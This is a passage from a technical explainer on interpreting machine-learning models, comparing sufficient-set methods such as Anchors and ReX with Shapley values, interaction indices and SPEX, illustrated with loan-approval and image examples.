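They propose reporting three groups instead: pixels that the verifier proved irrelevant, pixels for which it found a change of decision, and pixels it could not resolve. For the digits, this gave about 207 pixels with a known change and 249 unresolved ones, in 74 minutes instead of four hours. Even these times somewhat understate how long the method would take on ordinary networks, because the networks tested had been trained to resist small changes.

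A guarantee over every possible input must also hold for unrealistic ones, so the verifier may reject a short explanation because of a 17-year-old with 20 years of work experience. As in combinatorial testing, the analyst can add constraints that exclude such cases, which can make the explanation shorter.

### Anchors

Anchors, a method from the creators of LIME, looks for a short rule that nearly fixes the decision and uses sampling to estimate how well the rule does so. As Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) describe it in *CFIRE*, the user supplies the case, a background distribution for drawing other inputs, and a precision threshold. Anchors starts with an empty rule and generates candidate conditions that the case satisfies. It draws samples to estimate each candidate's precision, adds the best one to the rule and repeats. Among rules that meet the threshold, it looks for the one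 with the highest coverage.

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the case. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The table gives both for the lender with the guarantor rule, assuming each feature is present in half of the applicants, independently of the others.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 62.5% | 100% |
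| Steady job | 75% | 50% |
| Clean record | 75% | 50% |
| Guarantor | 100% | 50% |
| Steady job, clean record | 100% | 25% |

With a threshold of 95 percent, Anchors would choose "guarantor". A rule is sufficient in the formal sense if its precision is 100 percent over all possible inputs. Any lower precision depends on the background distribution. If 90 percent of applicants had clean records, "steady job" alone would reach a precision of 95 percent and meet the threshold, even though the model and the applicant had not changed. The rule would fairly summarize what happens to most applicants with steady jobs, but it would omit the clean record, which also matters.

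Anchors works on any model the analyst can run, but it doesn't provide the certainty of a formal proof. Its sampling does provide clearly stronger evidence about a combination than a small covering array, which includes each combination only a few times.

### Three tests out of three

A pair of values, such as "segment 10 masked, segment 12 masked", occurs on average in three of the 12 tests in the image study's pairwise array. If the label changes in all three, how often might it stay the same in other tests that contain the pair?

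An exception is a test that contains the pair but in which the label stays the same. If we treat the three tests as random draws from all those containing the pair, the chance of seeing no exception in n draws is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the share of exceptions. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Tests without an exception | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
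|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A pair that changes the label in three out of three tests could still fail to change it more than half the time. Adding two confirming tests from BEN lowers the upper bound on this failure rate only to 45 percent.

Even these bounds are too optimistic for a pair that the analyst picked because it fitted the results. In the worked example from the image study, the label changed in 8 of the 12 tests. If a pair has no effect and occurs in three tests, the chance that the label changed in all three is (8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10), or about 25 percent. With 760 pairs of values to choose from, about 190 would look suspicious by chance. The bounds are valid only for new tests run after the analyst has chosen the pair.

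A covering array has one advantage over random draws. An array of strength 3 contains the pair together with both values of every other segment, so if the label changes in all of those tests, no other segment can cancel the effect by itself. Random tests can't guarantee this, though 59 of them would almost certainly reveal a segment that could. Random tests are less reliable at finding rarer exceptions. If the label stays the same only when five other segments have particular values, those values occur together in one random test in 32, and 59 tests would miss them about 15 percent of the time.

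Running 59 more tests takes very little time on an image classifier, so there is little reason to stop at three. The analyst still has to decide what to sample. Random masking hides about half the picture, so it would be better to vary the amount of masking and to include the original image with only the pair changed.

### DeepCover and ReX

Youcheng Sun, Hana Chockler, Daniel Kroening and a colleague used ideas from software fault localisation to find sufficient sets. Their 2020 tool, DeepCover, masks randomly chosen pixels and scores each pixel by how likely it is to contribute to the decision. It then adds pixels until the model gives the original label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which uses covering arrays to find parts whose removal changes the label.

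DeepCover developed into ReX, according to *You Only Explain Once* (2023). ReX works as follows:

1. It divides the image into four parts and runs the model with different combinations of them masked. There are only 16 combinations, so it needs no covering array.
2. It gives each part a responsibility score. A part that restores the label alone scores 1. If the smallest group that restores the label has five parts, each part in it scores 1/5.
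3. It divides the parts with high scores further and tests them in the same way.
4. It repeats the process, 20 times by default, to build up a map of scores.
5. It adds pixels in order of their scores until the model gives the original label.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; journal version June 2026) reports that the resulting explanations cover 3 to 5 percent of the image on average. The method does not guarantee that these explanations are minimal, but it checks each one on the model itself, whereas LIME relies on a simpler model fitted to the samples.

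These explanations are far smaller than the verified ones partly because they make a weaker claim. ReX checks that the chosen pixels produce the label when every other pixel is replaced with a particular masking value. The label may change when some of those other pixels are restored. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph that a network labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels is enough to produce that label, but adding a few more of its pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

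Kelly and Chockler define a stronger version, in which the chosen pixels must produce the label against every background in a set. They prove that their causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones, but only if the set of backgrounds is as broad as the whole input space, which is too large to check with any practical number of masked images.

Complete explanations are sets of pixels that produce the label when everything else is masked and change it when they are masked themselves. Computing all the types of explanation, including this one, took about six seconds per image with a ResNet50 network. A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the network's confidence in that label is very low. For one photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence in the label was 0.6 on the whole image but only 0.04 on the small sufficient set. The set still counted as sufficient because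 no other label scored higher. A complete set that matched the original confidence covered 82 percent of the image.

The latest application, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), uses ReX on medical images and evaluates both sufficient and complete explanations. Masking remains a weak point because nearly every altered image ReX creates lies outside the distribution of normal images, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges.

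### Causes in the model and in the world

Chockler and colleagues call their explanations causal because they are based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, masked or visible, and one for the model's output. They assume that masking one pixel does not alter the others, which is true of image files. They find causes of the model's output, which BEN's experiments are also meant to find.

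Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explanation is a causal problem. He separates the causal structure of a model from that of the world the data come from. He also distinguishes questions about what occurs together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Distinguishing combinations answer the first kind of question. Experiments on a model can answer the other two, but only about the model.

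NIST's June 2021 draft includes the example of detecting occupied rooms from air readings. If raising the carbon dioxide reading makes a model report that an empty room is occupied, the reading is a cause of the model's output. It is not a cause of occupancy, because people produce the carbon dioxide, and pumping more of it into the room does not bring people in.

Loan applicants face a similar problem when they treat an explanation as advice. An analyst can change "no steady job" to "steady job" in the input and leave everything else the same. But a person who takes a job may also earn more and move house, which shortens their time at the current address, and the model will respond to all of those changes. Predicting the new decision therefore requires knowing how the features affect each other in the real world. To predict whether the applicant will repay, an analyst needs to know how the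 features affect repayment, which they can't learn by running the lender's model.

Karimi argues that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering such questions. His proof depends on defining a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so it does not show that weaker explanations are useless. A lender can test whether its AI model uses postcodes by changing them and seeing whether the decisions change, without any theory of why people repay loans.

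## Scores for single features and scores for groups

Feature attribution gives each feature a score, so an analyst can report that one feature mattered four times as much as another. A sufficient set or an inducing combination shows only whether a feature is included. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a steady job and a clean record. For an applicant with all three, Shapley values assign 2/3 of the approval to the guarantor and 1/6 each to the job and the record. These scores are averages over many altered versions of the applicant, and attribution methods differ in which versions they use and how they weight them.

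### LIME's local fit

LIME relies on the idea that a simple formula can imitate a complicated model near a single case. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the segments of a photograph.
2. Make altered copies, each of which keeps a random selection of the parts.
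3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select at most K parts, and fit a linear formula that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, it gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the "Atheism" class.

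Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. The list of parts also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing segments will not reveal the reason. The random copies add some uncertainty too, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

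### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present.

An analyst finds the Shapley values by adding the features one at a time and noting how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. For the lender, exactly one feature in each order turns a refusal into an approval.

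| Order of arrival | Feature that produces the approval |
|---|---|
| job, record, guarantor | record |
| job, guarantor, record | guarantor |
| record, job, guarantor | job |
| record, guarantor, job | guarantor |
| guarantor, job, record | guarantor |
| guarantor, record, job | guarantor |

The guarantor does so in four of the six orders, and the job and the record in one each. The general formula for n features gives the same result without listing the orders:

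φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the output for the case minus the output with every feature absent.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every context receive the same attribution.
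- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy" and add consistency, which means that if a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every context, its attribution cannot fall. LIME's weights don't guarantee either property.

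*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result holds only once the analyst has fixed v, and that the axioms do not determine how to evaluate the model when a feature is absent.

### How SHAP estimates the values

An exact calculation needs the output for every set of features, which for 20 features means more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of them and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with a different weight for each version of the input:

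weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) × m × (n − m) ]

Here m is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for versions with all features present or all absent, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. If the fit included all the versions, it would give the exact Shapley values.

With 20 features, Kernel SHAP puts about 30 percent of the remaining weight on versions of the picture with only one feature present or only one absent. Most rows of a pairwise covering array mask about half the features, so Kernel SHAP relies more than the array does on pictures that are nearly intact or nearly blank.

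Two methods improve the fit by adding terms for groups of features, though they report scores only for single features. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds a chosen list of such terms and then recovers the Shapley values from the larger formula. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) keeps only terms for odd numbers of features, because the even ones have no effect on Shapley values, and uses decision trees to choose which of these to include. It reports greater accuracy than RegressionMSR, the best earlier method in its comparison.

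The even terms drop out because a Shapley value depends only on differences between the output with a set of features and the output with all the other features. Any part of the model's behaviour that is the same for both cancels out. This makes estimation easier, but Shapley values cannot show that part of the behaviour.

### What "absent" means

Most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to fill in the absent ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. This requires conditional sampling, which draws the absent values from cases that resemble the applicant. To simplify the calculation, they then assume that the features are independent, which allows marginal sampling, where the absent values can come from any case in the data.

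The two can give different answers when features are related. Suppose a model approves everyone with a clean payment record and ignores addresses. In the lender's data, half the applicants have a clean record and all of them live in the north, while the rest live in the south. The table explains the approval of an applicant with a clean record who lives in the north.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
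|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only the record known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only the address known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the record | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the address | 0 | 0.25 |

Marginal sampling correctly gives the address no credit, but it has to run the model on southern applicants with clean records, and the data contain none. Conditional sampling avoids such applicants but gives the address half the credit, even though the model never uses it. Conditional scores describe what an observer could predict from each feature. They can be useful in an audit for discrimination, because ethnicity would receive credit if the model used postcodes as a substitute for it. That credit would be misleading as evidence that the model uses ethnicity directly.

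Software does not always define SHAP values the same way. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that Kernel SHAP assumes features are independent, while *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines SHAP values for tree models with conditional dependence. Two analysts can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same applicant without either having made a mistake.

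### Four functions that single scores confuse

A model with two on/off features, x1 and x2, is the simplest way to see what single scores leave out. The case to explain has both features, written (1,1), and the baseline (0,0) has neither. AND outputs 1 if both features are present, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The average outputs half the number of features present. The interaction in the table is v(1,1) − v(1,0) − v(0,1) + v(0,0).

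| Function | Output at (1,1) | Shapley values | Interaction | Minimal sufficient sets | Changes that alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 | {x1, x2} | removing either or both |
| OR | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 | {x1}, {x2} | removing both |
| Average | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 | {x1, x2} | removing either or both |
| XOR | 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 | {x1, x2} | removing either, but not both |

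Suppose x1 is a steady job and x2 is a clean record. An approved applicant who learns that each contributed ½ cannot tell whether they would lose the loan if they lost the job. They would lose it under AND but keep it under OR. With the average, the score would fall by half, and the decision would depend on the lender's cut-off.

XOR is worse, because both features score zero even though changing either one reverses the output. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the second lowers it by 1, so each feature's average contribution is zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, even though the dummy axiom guarantees that irrelevant features get zero.

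Sufficient sets separate OR from the other functions, but they are the same for AND, the average and XOR. The interaction has a different value in each of the four rows, so it adds information that neither the Shapley values nor the sufficient sets provide.

LIME can distinguish AND from OR, depending on σ. The next table gives each feature's score, assuming LIME samples the four versions equally often and D² is the number of missing features.

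| Function | Very large σ | σ = 1.2 | Very small σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |

With a large σ, all versions count equally and the scores match the Shapley values. With a small σ, the scores approach the effect of removing one feature from the original, which is what the applicant with the steady job wanted to know. But a score of 2/3 means little to someone who doesn't know σ. Also, at σ = 1.2, the fitted formula for AND gives 8/9 at (1,1) instead of 1, so it lacks local accuracy.

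### Interaction across a whole data set

Statisticians have long measured interactions over a population rather than for one case. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a model into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair and so on:

f(x) = f<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) + …

Each function contains only what the functions of fewer features leave unexplained, and averages to zero over each of its features. If the features are independent, the variances of these functions add up to the variance of the model's output, so an analyst can calculate what share of the variance comes from interactions. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses this kind of decomposition as a common framework for attribution methods.

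Friedman's H, named after the statistician Jerome Friedman, applies the same idea to one pair of features. It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when the analyst fixes one or two features and lets the others vary as they do in the data. With each partial dependence function PD shifted to average zero, the statistic is

H² = Σ [ PD<sub>ij</sub> − PD<sub>i</sub> − PD<sub>j</sub> ]² / Σ PD<sub>ij</sub>²

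where the sums cover all the cases. H² is 0 if the two effects simply add up, and 1 if the pair has only a joint effect. The table applies it to the four functions, with independent features that are each present in 50 or 90 percent of cases.

| Function | H² at 50% | H² at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| OR | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0.22 |

Squaring removes the sign, so H² has the same value for AND and OR when each feature is present in half the cases. H² also changes with the population. When most applicants have both features, an AND model looks almost additive, because an applicant who lacks one feature usually still has the other. An analyst who used H² to decide which pairs to investigate could easily miss this pair.

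### Interaction scores for a single case

For one case, the calculation starts with the interaction in a particular context T, which is a set of other features that are already present:

Δ<sub>ij</sub>(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The formula for a larger group S alternates signs in the same way over all subsets of S. For the lender with the guarantor rule, each pair of features has two possible contexts.

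| Pair | Third feature absent | Third feature present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, record | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| job, guarantor | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| record, guarantor | 0 | −1 | −½ |

Neither the job nor the record is enough without the other, so their pair has a positive score. The guarantor can replace either of them, so its pairs have negative scores. This matches the earlier analysis, in which {job, record} was a sufficient set and the two pairs with the guarantor were contrastive sets. The match does not hold in general. In the AND function, for example, each feature is a contrastive set by itself.

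The interaction between features also depends on how the absent features are filled in. In the address example, the model uses only the record, but conditional sampling gives the record and the address an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, while marginal sampling gives zero.

With more features there are many contexts, and each interaction score takes a different weighted average over them. The table gives the weights for groups of k features, where k is the largest group size the analyst wants to score and t is the number of features in the context.

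| Score | Weight of each context | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | t! (n − t − k)! / (n − k + 1)! | same formula, with the group's own size in place of k |
| Shapley–Taylor | (k / n) / C(n − 1, t) | interaction with no other feature present |
| Faith-Shap | [(2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)²] × (k + t − 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + k − 1)! | from a weighted fit |

The first two scores can also be described by adding features in a random order. The Shapley interaction index adds the whole group at once, as if it were a single feature, and the context is the set of features added before it. Shapley–Taylor adds every feature separately, and the context is the set of features added before any member of the group. That set is usually smaller, so Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to contexts with few features.

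*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding terms for groups of up to k features. It keeps the same weights, and the resulting formula is the best approximation of the model that those terms and weights allow.

### Which axioms each score keeps

The four Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups of features, but they no longer determine a single formula. Every index therefore needs a further requirement, and some drop the efficiency axiom. Tsai and colleagues compare five indices, all of which satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

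| Index | Efficiency | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | no | recursive axiom |
| Banzhaf interaction index | no | recursive axiom and 2-efficiency |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | yes | best weighted fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | best fit with equal weights, 2-efficiency |

Under the recursive axiom, the score of a pair is the change in one feature's score when the other goes from always absent to always present. Under interaction distribution, a joint effect of many features may not count towards groups of fewer than k features, so it all goes to groups of exactly k. The two Banzhaf indices give every context the same weight. They replace efficiency with 2-efficiency, under which the score of two features merged into one is the sum of their separate scores.

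Another variant, called k-SII or n-Shapley values, keeps the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and adjusts the scores of smaller groups so that all the scores sum to the total being explained. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) defines several of these indices by their axioms.

To see how the two kinds of score differ, suppose a model gives an applicant 1 point each for a steady job, a clean record and a guarantor, plus 3 bonus points for having all three. An applicant with all three gets 6 points. The last two columns show what the scores would predict for applicants with only one or two of the features, who actually get 1 and 2 points respectively.

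| Score, for groups of up to two | Each feature | Each pair | Sum | Prediction for one feature | Prediction for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values only | 2 | none | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap and k-SII | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This adapts an example from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), in which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal argue that each feature should get its own points and the pairs should share the bonus equally. Only Shapley–Taylor does this. They object that the Shapley interaction index inflates the pair scores, and that correcting the sum then distorts the scores for single features. For a bonus of c points, they print the corrected score as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c is above 6.

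Faith-Shap inflates the same pairs in this example, but it approximates the model better. Its predictions are off by 0.5 for applicants with one or two features, while Shapley–Taylor's are exact for applicants with one and off by 1 for those with two. The sum of squared errors over all six of these applicants is 1.5 for Faith-Shap and 3 for Shapley–Taylor.

Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their score, Faith-Shap, more clearly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two, so a person alone produces nothing. In a team, each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation, so the full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is close to how the team works. Shapley–Taylor gives each person zero because a person alone produces nothing. The pair scores must then be equal and add up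 to zero, so each pair also gets zero.

Shapley–Taylor is easier to interpret when an analyst wants to know what a feature does by itself, and Faith-Shap is preferable when the scores have to predict the output for many altered versions of the input. The analyst should at least name the index used, because the same pair of features can score 1 point on one index and 1.5 on another.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried Shapley–Taylor on trained models. In a film review with the words "won't be disappointed", the interaction representing the negation accounted for 78 percent of the total change in the sentiment score. In a random forest predicting house prices, the features in most of the influential pairs partly duplicated each other, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute to correlated features.

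### Computing the scores for trees

Decision trees make interaction scores easy to calculate because each leaf corresponds to a combination of features. One leaf of a loan model might apply to everyone with a steady job and a clean record but no guarantor. Whether a version of the input reaches this leaf depends only on those three features, so the program can calculate the leaf's contribution to any interaction score with a short formula. The exact score is the sum of all the leaves' contributions. Features that never occur on the same path have no interaction.

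Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, generalise an existing algorithm in this way to cover a wide family of indices. Computing one score takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. The earlier method they compare it with first converts the tree into another mathematical form, and its worst-case running time is proportional to 4<sup>d</sup> for a tree of depth d.

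*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses a different structure, the tensor network, which represents a large table of numbers as many small connected ones. To score a group of features, the method gives all the features outside it the same intermediate setting, t, instead of switching each one fully on or off. The interaction of a group of k out of n features is then a polynomial in t of degree at most n − k, and the score can be computed from its coefficients. For a pair among 20 features, 19 settings of t determine the polynomial. Each setting requires evaluating the network for the four on/off combinations of the pair, so 76 evaluations replace more than a million.

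### Computing them for black boxes

For other models, the analyst has to estimate the scores from a limited number of runs. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a free Python library for this. The user supplies the model, some data, the largest group size and a limit on the number of runs, such as 1,024. The library includes seven algorithms for estimating interaction scores and another seven for Shapley values, and it supports both marginal and conditional sampling. It can also compute 18 indices exactly when there are few features. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shapiq*, version 1.3.0 of June 2025 added SPEX, a method for much larger inputs.

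Muschalik and colleagues also assembled 100 benchmark problems. For problems with up to 16 players, they ran every possible version in advance, up to 65,536 per problem, so that researchers can compare estimates with exact answers. No algorithm was best on every problem. Regression-based methods, such as Kernel SHAP and its extension to interactions, did best at explaining single predictions, while methods that group the versions by size did best at valuing training data, where the number of examples affects the result.

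In the examples Muschalik and colleagues plot, joint effects involved smaller groups for single predictions than for data valuation. Adding pair scores to single scores made the explanations match the models' outputs much more closely. The gain depends on the model, and they note that larger groups are necessary when their joint effects dominate. They recommend k-SII as a default, but warn that showing people many interactions may overload them.

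Thies and colleagues combine the advantages of trees with the freedom to explain any model. Their method, ProxySHAP, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of altered inputs.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs from the list of features present.
3. Calculate the exact interaction scores of the trees.
4. If it is worthwhile, estimate the scores of the remaining error from the same sample and add them.

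Without the last step, the scores describe the trees, which may differ from the model. But this correction is noisy, and the noise can exceed the error it is meant to remove. The bound on its variance grows with n<sup>k−1</sup> divided by the number of runs. With 100 features, n<sup>k−1</sup> is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is far larger than n<sup>k−1</sup>.

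Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 data sets and report lower errors than the best earlier methods with both small and large budgets. Many of the tabular models tested were made of decision trees, which may have favoured ProxySHAP because it imitates models with trees. The researchers acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP also did better on image, language and graph models.

Exact scores could not be computed for CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, because each example had about 60 to 72 parts. The methods were instead tested by removing or adding parts in order of their scores and measuring how the output changed. ProxySHAP did better than the two alternatives. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

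### An average and a condition

An interaction score averages over many contexts, while a combination is a condition on particular values. For example, a lender might approve anyone with at least two of three features: a steady job, a clean record and a guarantor. A tester would report three combinations, each a pair of features that is enough for approval.

The pair "steady job, clean record" has an interaction of 1 if the applicant has no guarantor. With a guarantor it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either feature is then enough and the second adds nothing. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally, so this pair scores zero, as do the other two pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority rules like this one to argue for Shapley–Taylor, which gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap also gives all three pairs zero, and it gives each feature 1/3. A model that adds up three equal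 contributions would get the same scores, so a reader couldn't tell from them that any pair was enough.

Averaging also splits the score for a large combination among many smaller groups. If a model approves only applicants who have six particular features, Shapley–Taylor with k = 2 gives each of the 15 pairs among them a score of 1/15. A reader would have to notice that these 15 small scores belong together, whereas a single 6-way combination shows the rule directly.

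Scores are better for models that add up many small effects. In the earlier tiger photograph, each of 20 segments contributed 5 points, and the label changed once the score fell below 45. Attributing the score gives 5 points to each segment and zero to every interaction, which describes the model completely. Changing the label requires masking 12 segments, and any 12 will do, so there are 125,970 equally short explanations. Reporting only one would suggest that those 12 segments were special.

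A pairwise covering array for 20 segments needs as few as eight tests. A regression for all the single and pair scores has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 unknowns, so it needs at least 211 runs unless the analyst assumes that most of the scores are zero. ProxySHAP relies on a similar assumption when it assigns no interaction to features that never share a path in its trees. The covering array needs fewer runs because it estimates no scores. It can reveal that some pair changes the label, but it cannot measure how much each pair contributes.

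A SHAP score compares a feature's value in the case with a baseline or with an average over other values. If a model refuses people with a job tenure of under one year and treats all longer tenures alike, the average combines the one range that leads to refusal with many that don't. A covering array instead tests each listed range separately, so the explanation can show which range leads to the refusal.

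## Inputs with hundreds of parts and language models

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and 166,167,000 triples. If an analyst either keeps or masks each word, a covering array of 14 versions of the text can include all four combinations of kept and masked for every pair. Those versions can reveal that some pair changes a language model's answer, but they are far too few to identify the pair.

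### How many tests it takes to single out a pair

Suppose that masking one particular pair of words changes the answer, and nothing else does. Each test has two possible results, so 14 tests can produce 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 different patterns of results. With 499,500 possible pairs, about 30 pairs share each pattern on average. Identifying the pair takes at least 19 tests, because 2<sup>18</sup> is less than 499,500 and 2<sup>19</sup> is more. Identifying a triple takes at least 28 tests. These limits apply even if the analyst chooses each test after seeing the earlier results.

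The real numbers are higher, for several reasons:

- A test that masks half the words hides a given pair only a quarter of the time, so its result is fairly predictable and carries less information. With such tests, chosen in advance, the minimum rises to 24 for a pair and 51 for a triple.
- If 10 percent of results are wrong at random, even ideal tests must number about 36 for a pair and 52 for a triple.
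- If ten pairs each change the answer, finding all ten takes at least 168 tests without noise.

The model's score for an answer carries more information than whether the answer changed. Methods for long texts therefore measure the score.

### What SPEX assumes

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present SPEX, a method for finding interactions in inputs with about 1,000 parts. They assume that only a few word groups have much effect on the output. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

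SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each possible group of words:

f(m) = Σ<sub>k</sub> F(k) × (−1)<sup>number of words in group k that mask m hides</sup>

Each term has a fixed size, F(k), and changes sign whenever one more of its words is masked. Mathematicians call this the Fourier transform of a function of on/off inputs. A text of 1,000 words has 2<sup>1000</sup> coefficients F(k), and SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero.

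If the output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, the sum has a constant, a term for each word and a term for the pair, each with a coefficient of 1/4. With both words present, the terms add to 1. With one word masked, two terms become negative and the sum is 0. In general, an output that requires d words together has 2<sup>d</sup> equal coefficients. A tester would report a six-word condition as one combination, but SPEX has to find 64 small coefficients, so it works best when the combinations are short as well as few.

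### From masks to interactions

SPEX chooses all its masks in advance:

1. It assigns each word a random selection of eight imaginary switches, and masks the word whenever an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches produce 256 masked texts. SPEX does this with three independent assignments.
2. It runs the model on these texts and transforms each set of 256 outputs into 256 totals. Every coefficient contributes to exactly one total in each set. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones will be the only large one in their total.
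3. It repeats the runs with certain words flipped, so that masked words become visible and visible ones become masked. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped words include an odd number of words from its group. The sequence of sign changes identifies the group.
4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the totals in all three sets, which may leave another large coefficient alone in a total. It then repeats the search.
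5. It adds up the terms it has found. The resulting formula predicts the output for any mask, and the analyst can calculate Shapley values or interaction scores from it.

The third step resembles a binary search. If there were only eight words, numbered 0 to 7, and only single words mattered, three flips would be enough to identify a word, because whether the sign changed on each flip would give one binary digit of the word's number. This fails for groups, since words 1 and 2 together produce the same signs as word 3 alone.

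SPEX therefore takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. The code includes extra flips that distinguish small groups from each other, even when noise reverses some of the signs. Kang and colleagues used a version that guarantees recovery if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, SPEX can tolerate two wrong signs for a group of three words, but none for a group of five. A more refined decoder sometimes recovers groups beyond this limit.

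For a text of 1,000 words, the procedure takes 43,008 runs of the model with eight switches. Using four switches reduces this to 2,688 runs, but the procedure can then separate fewer coefficients. Doubling the length of the text increases the number of runs by only about 10 percent. For texts of up to 14 words, testing every possible masked version takes fewer runs than the eight-switch procedure.

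### How well SPEX predicts the output

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it on two question-answering data sets, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding items from a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The parts of the input were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. For the questions, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer.

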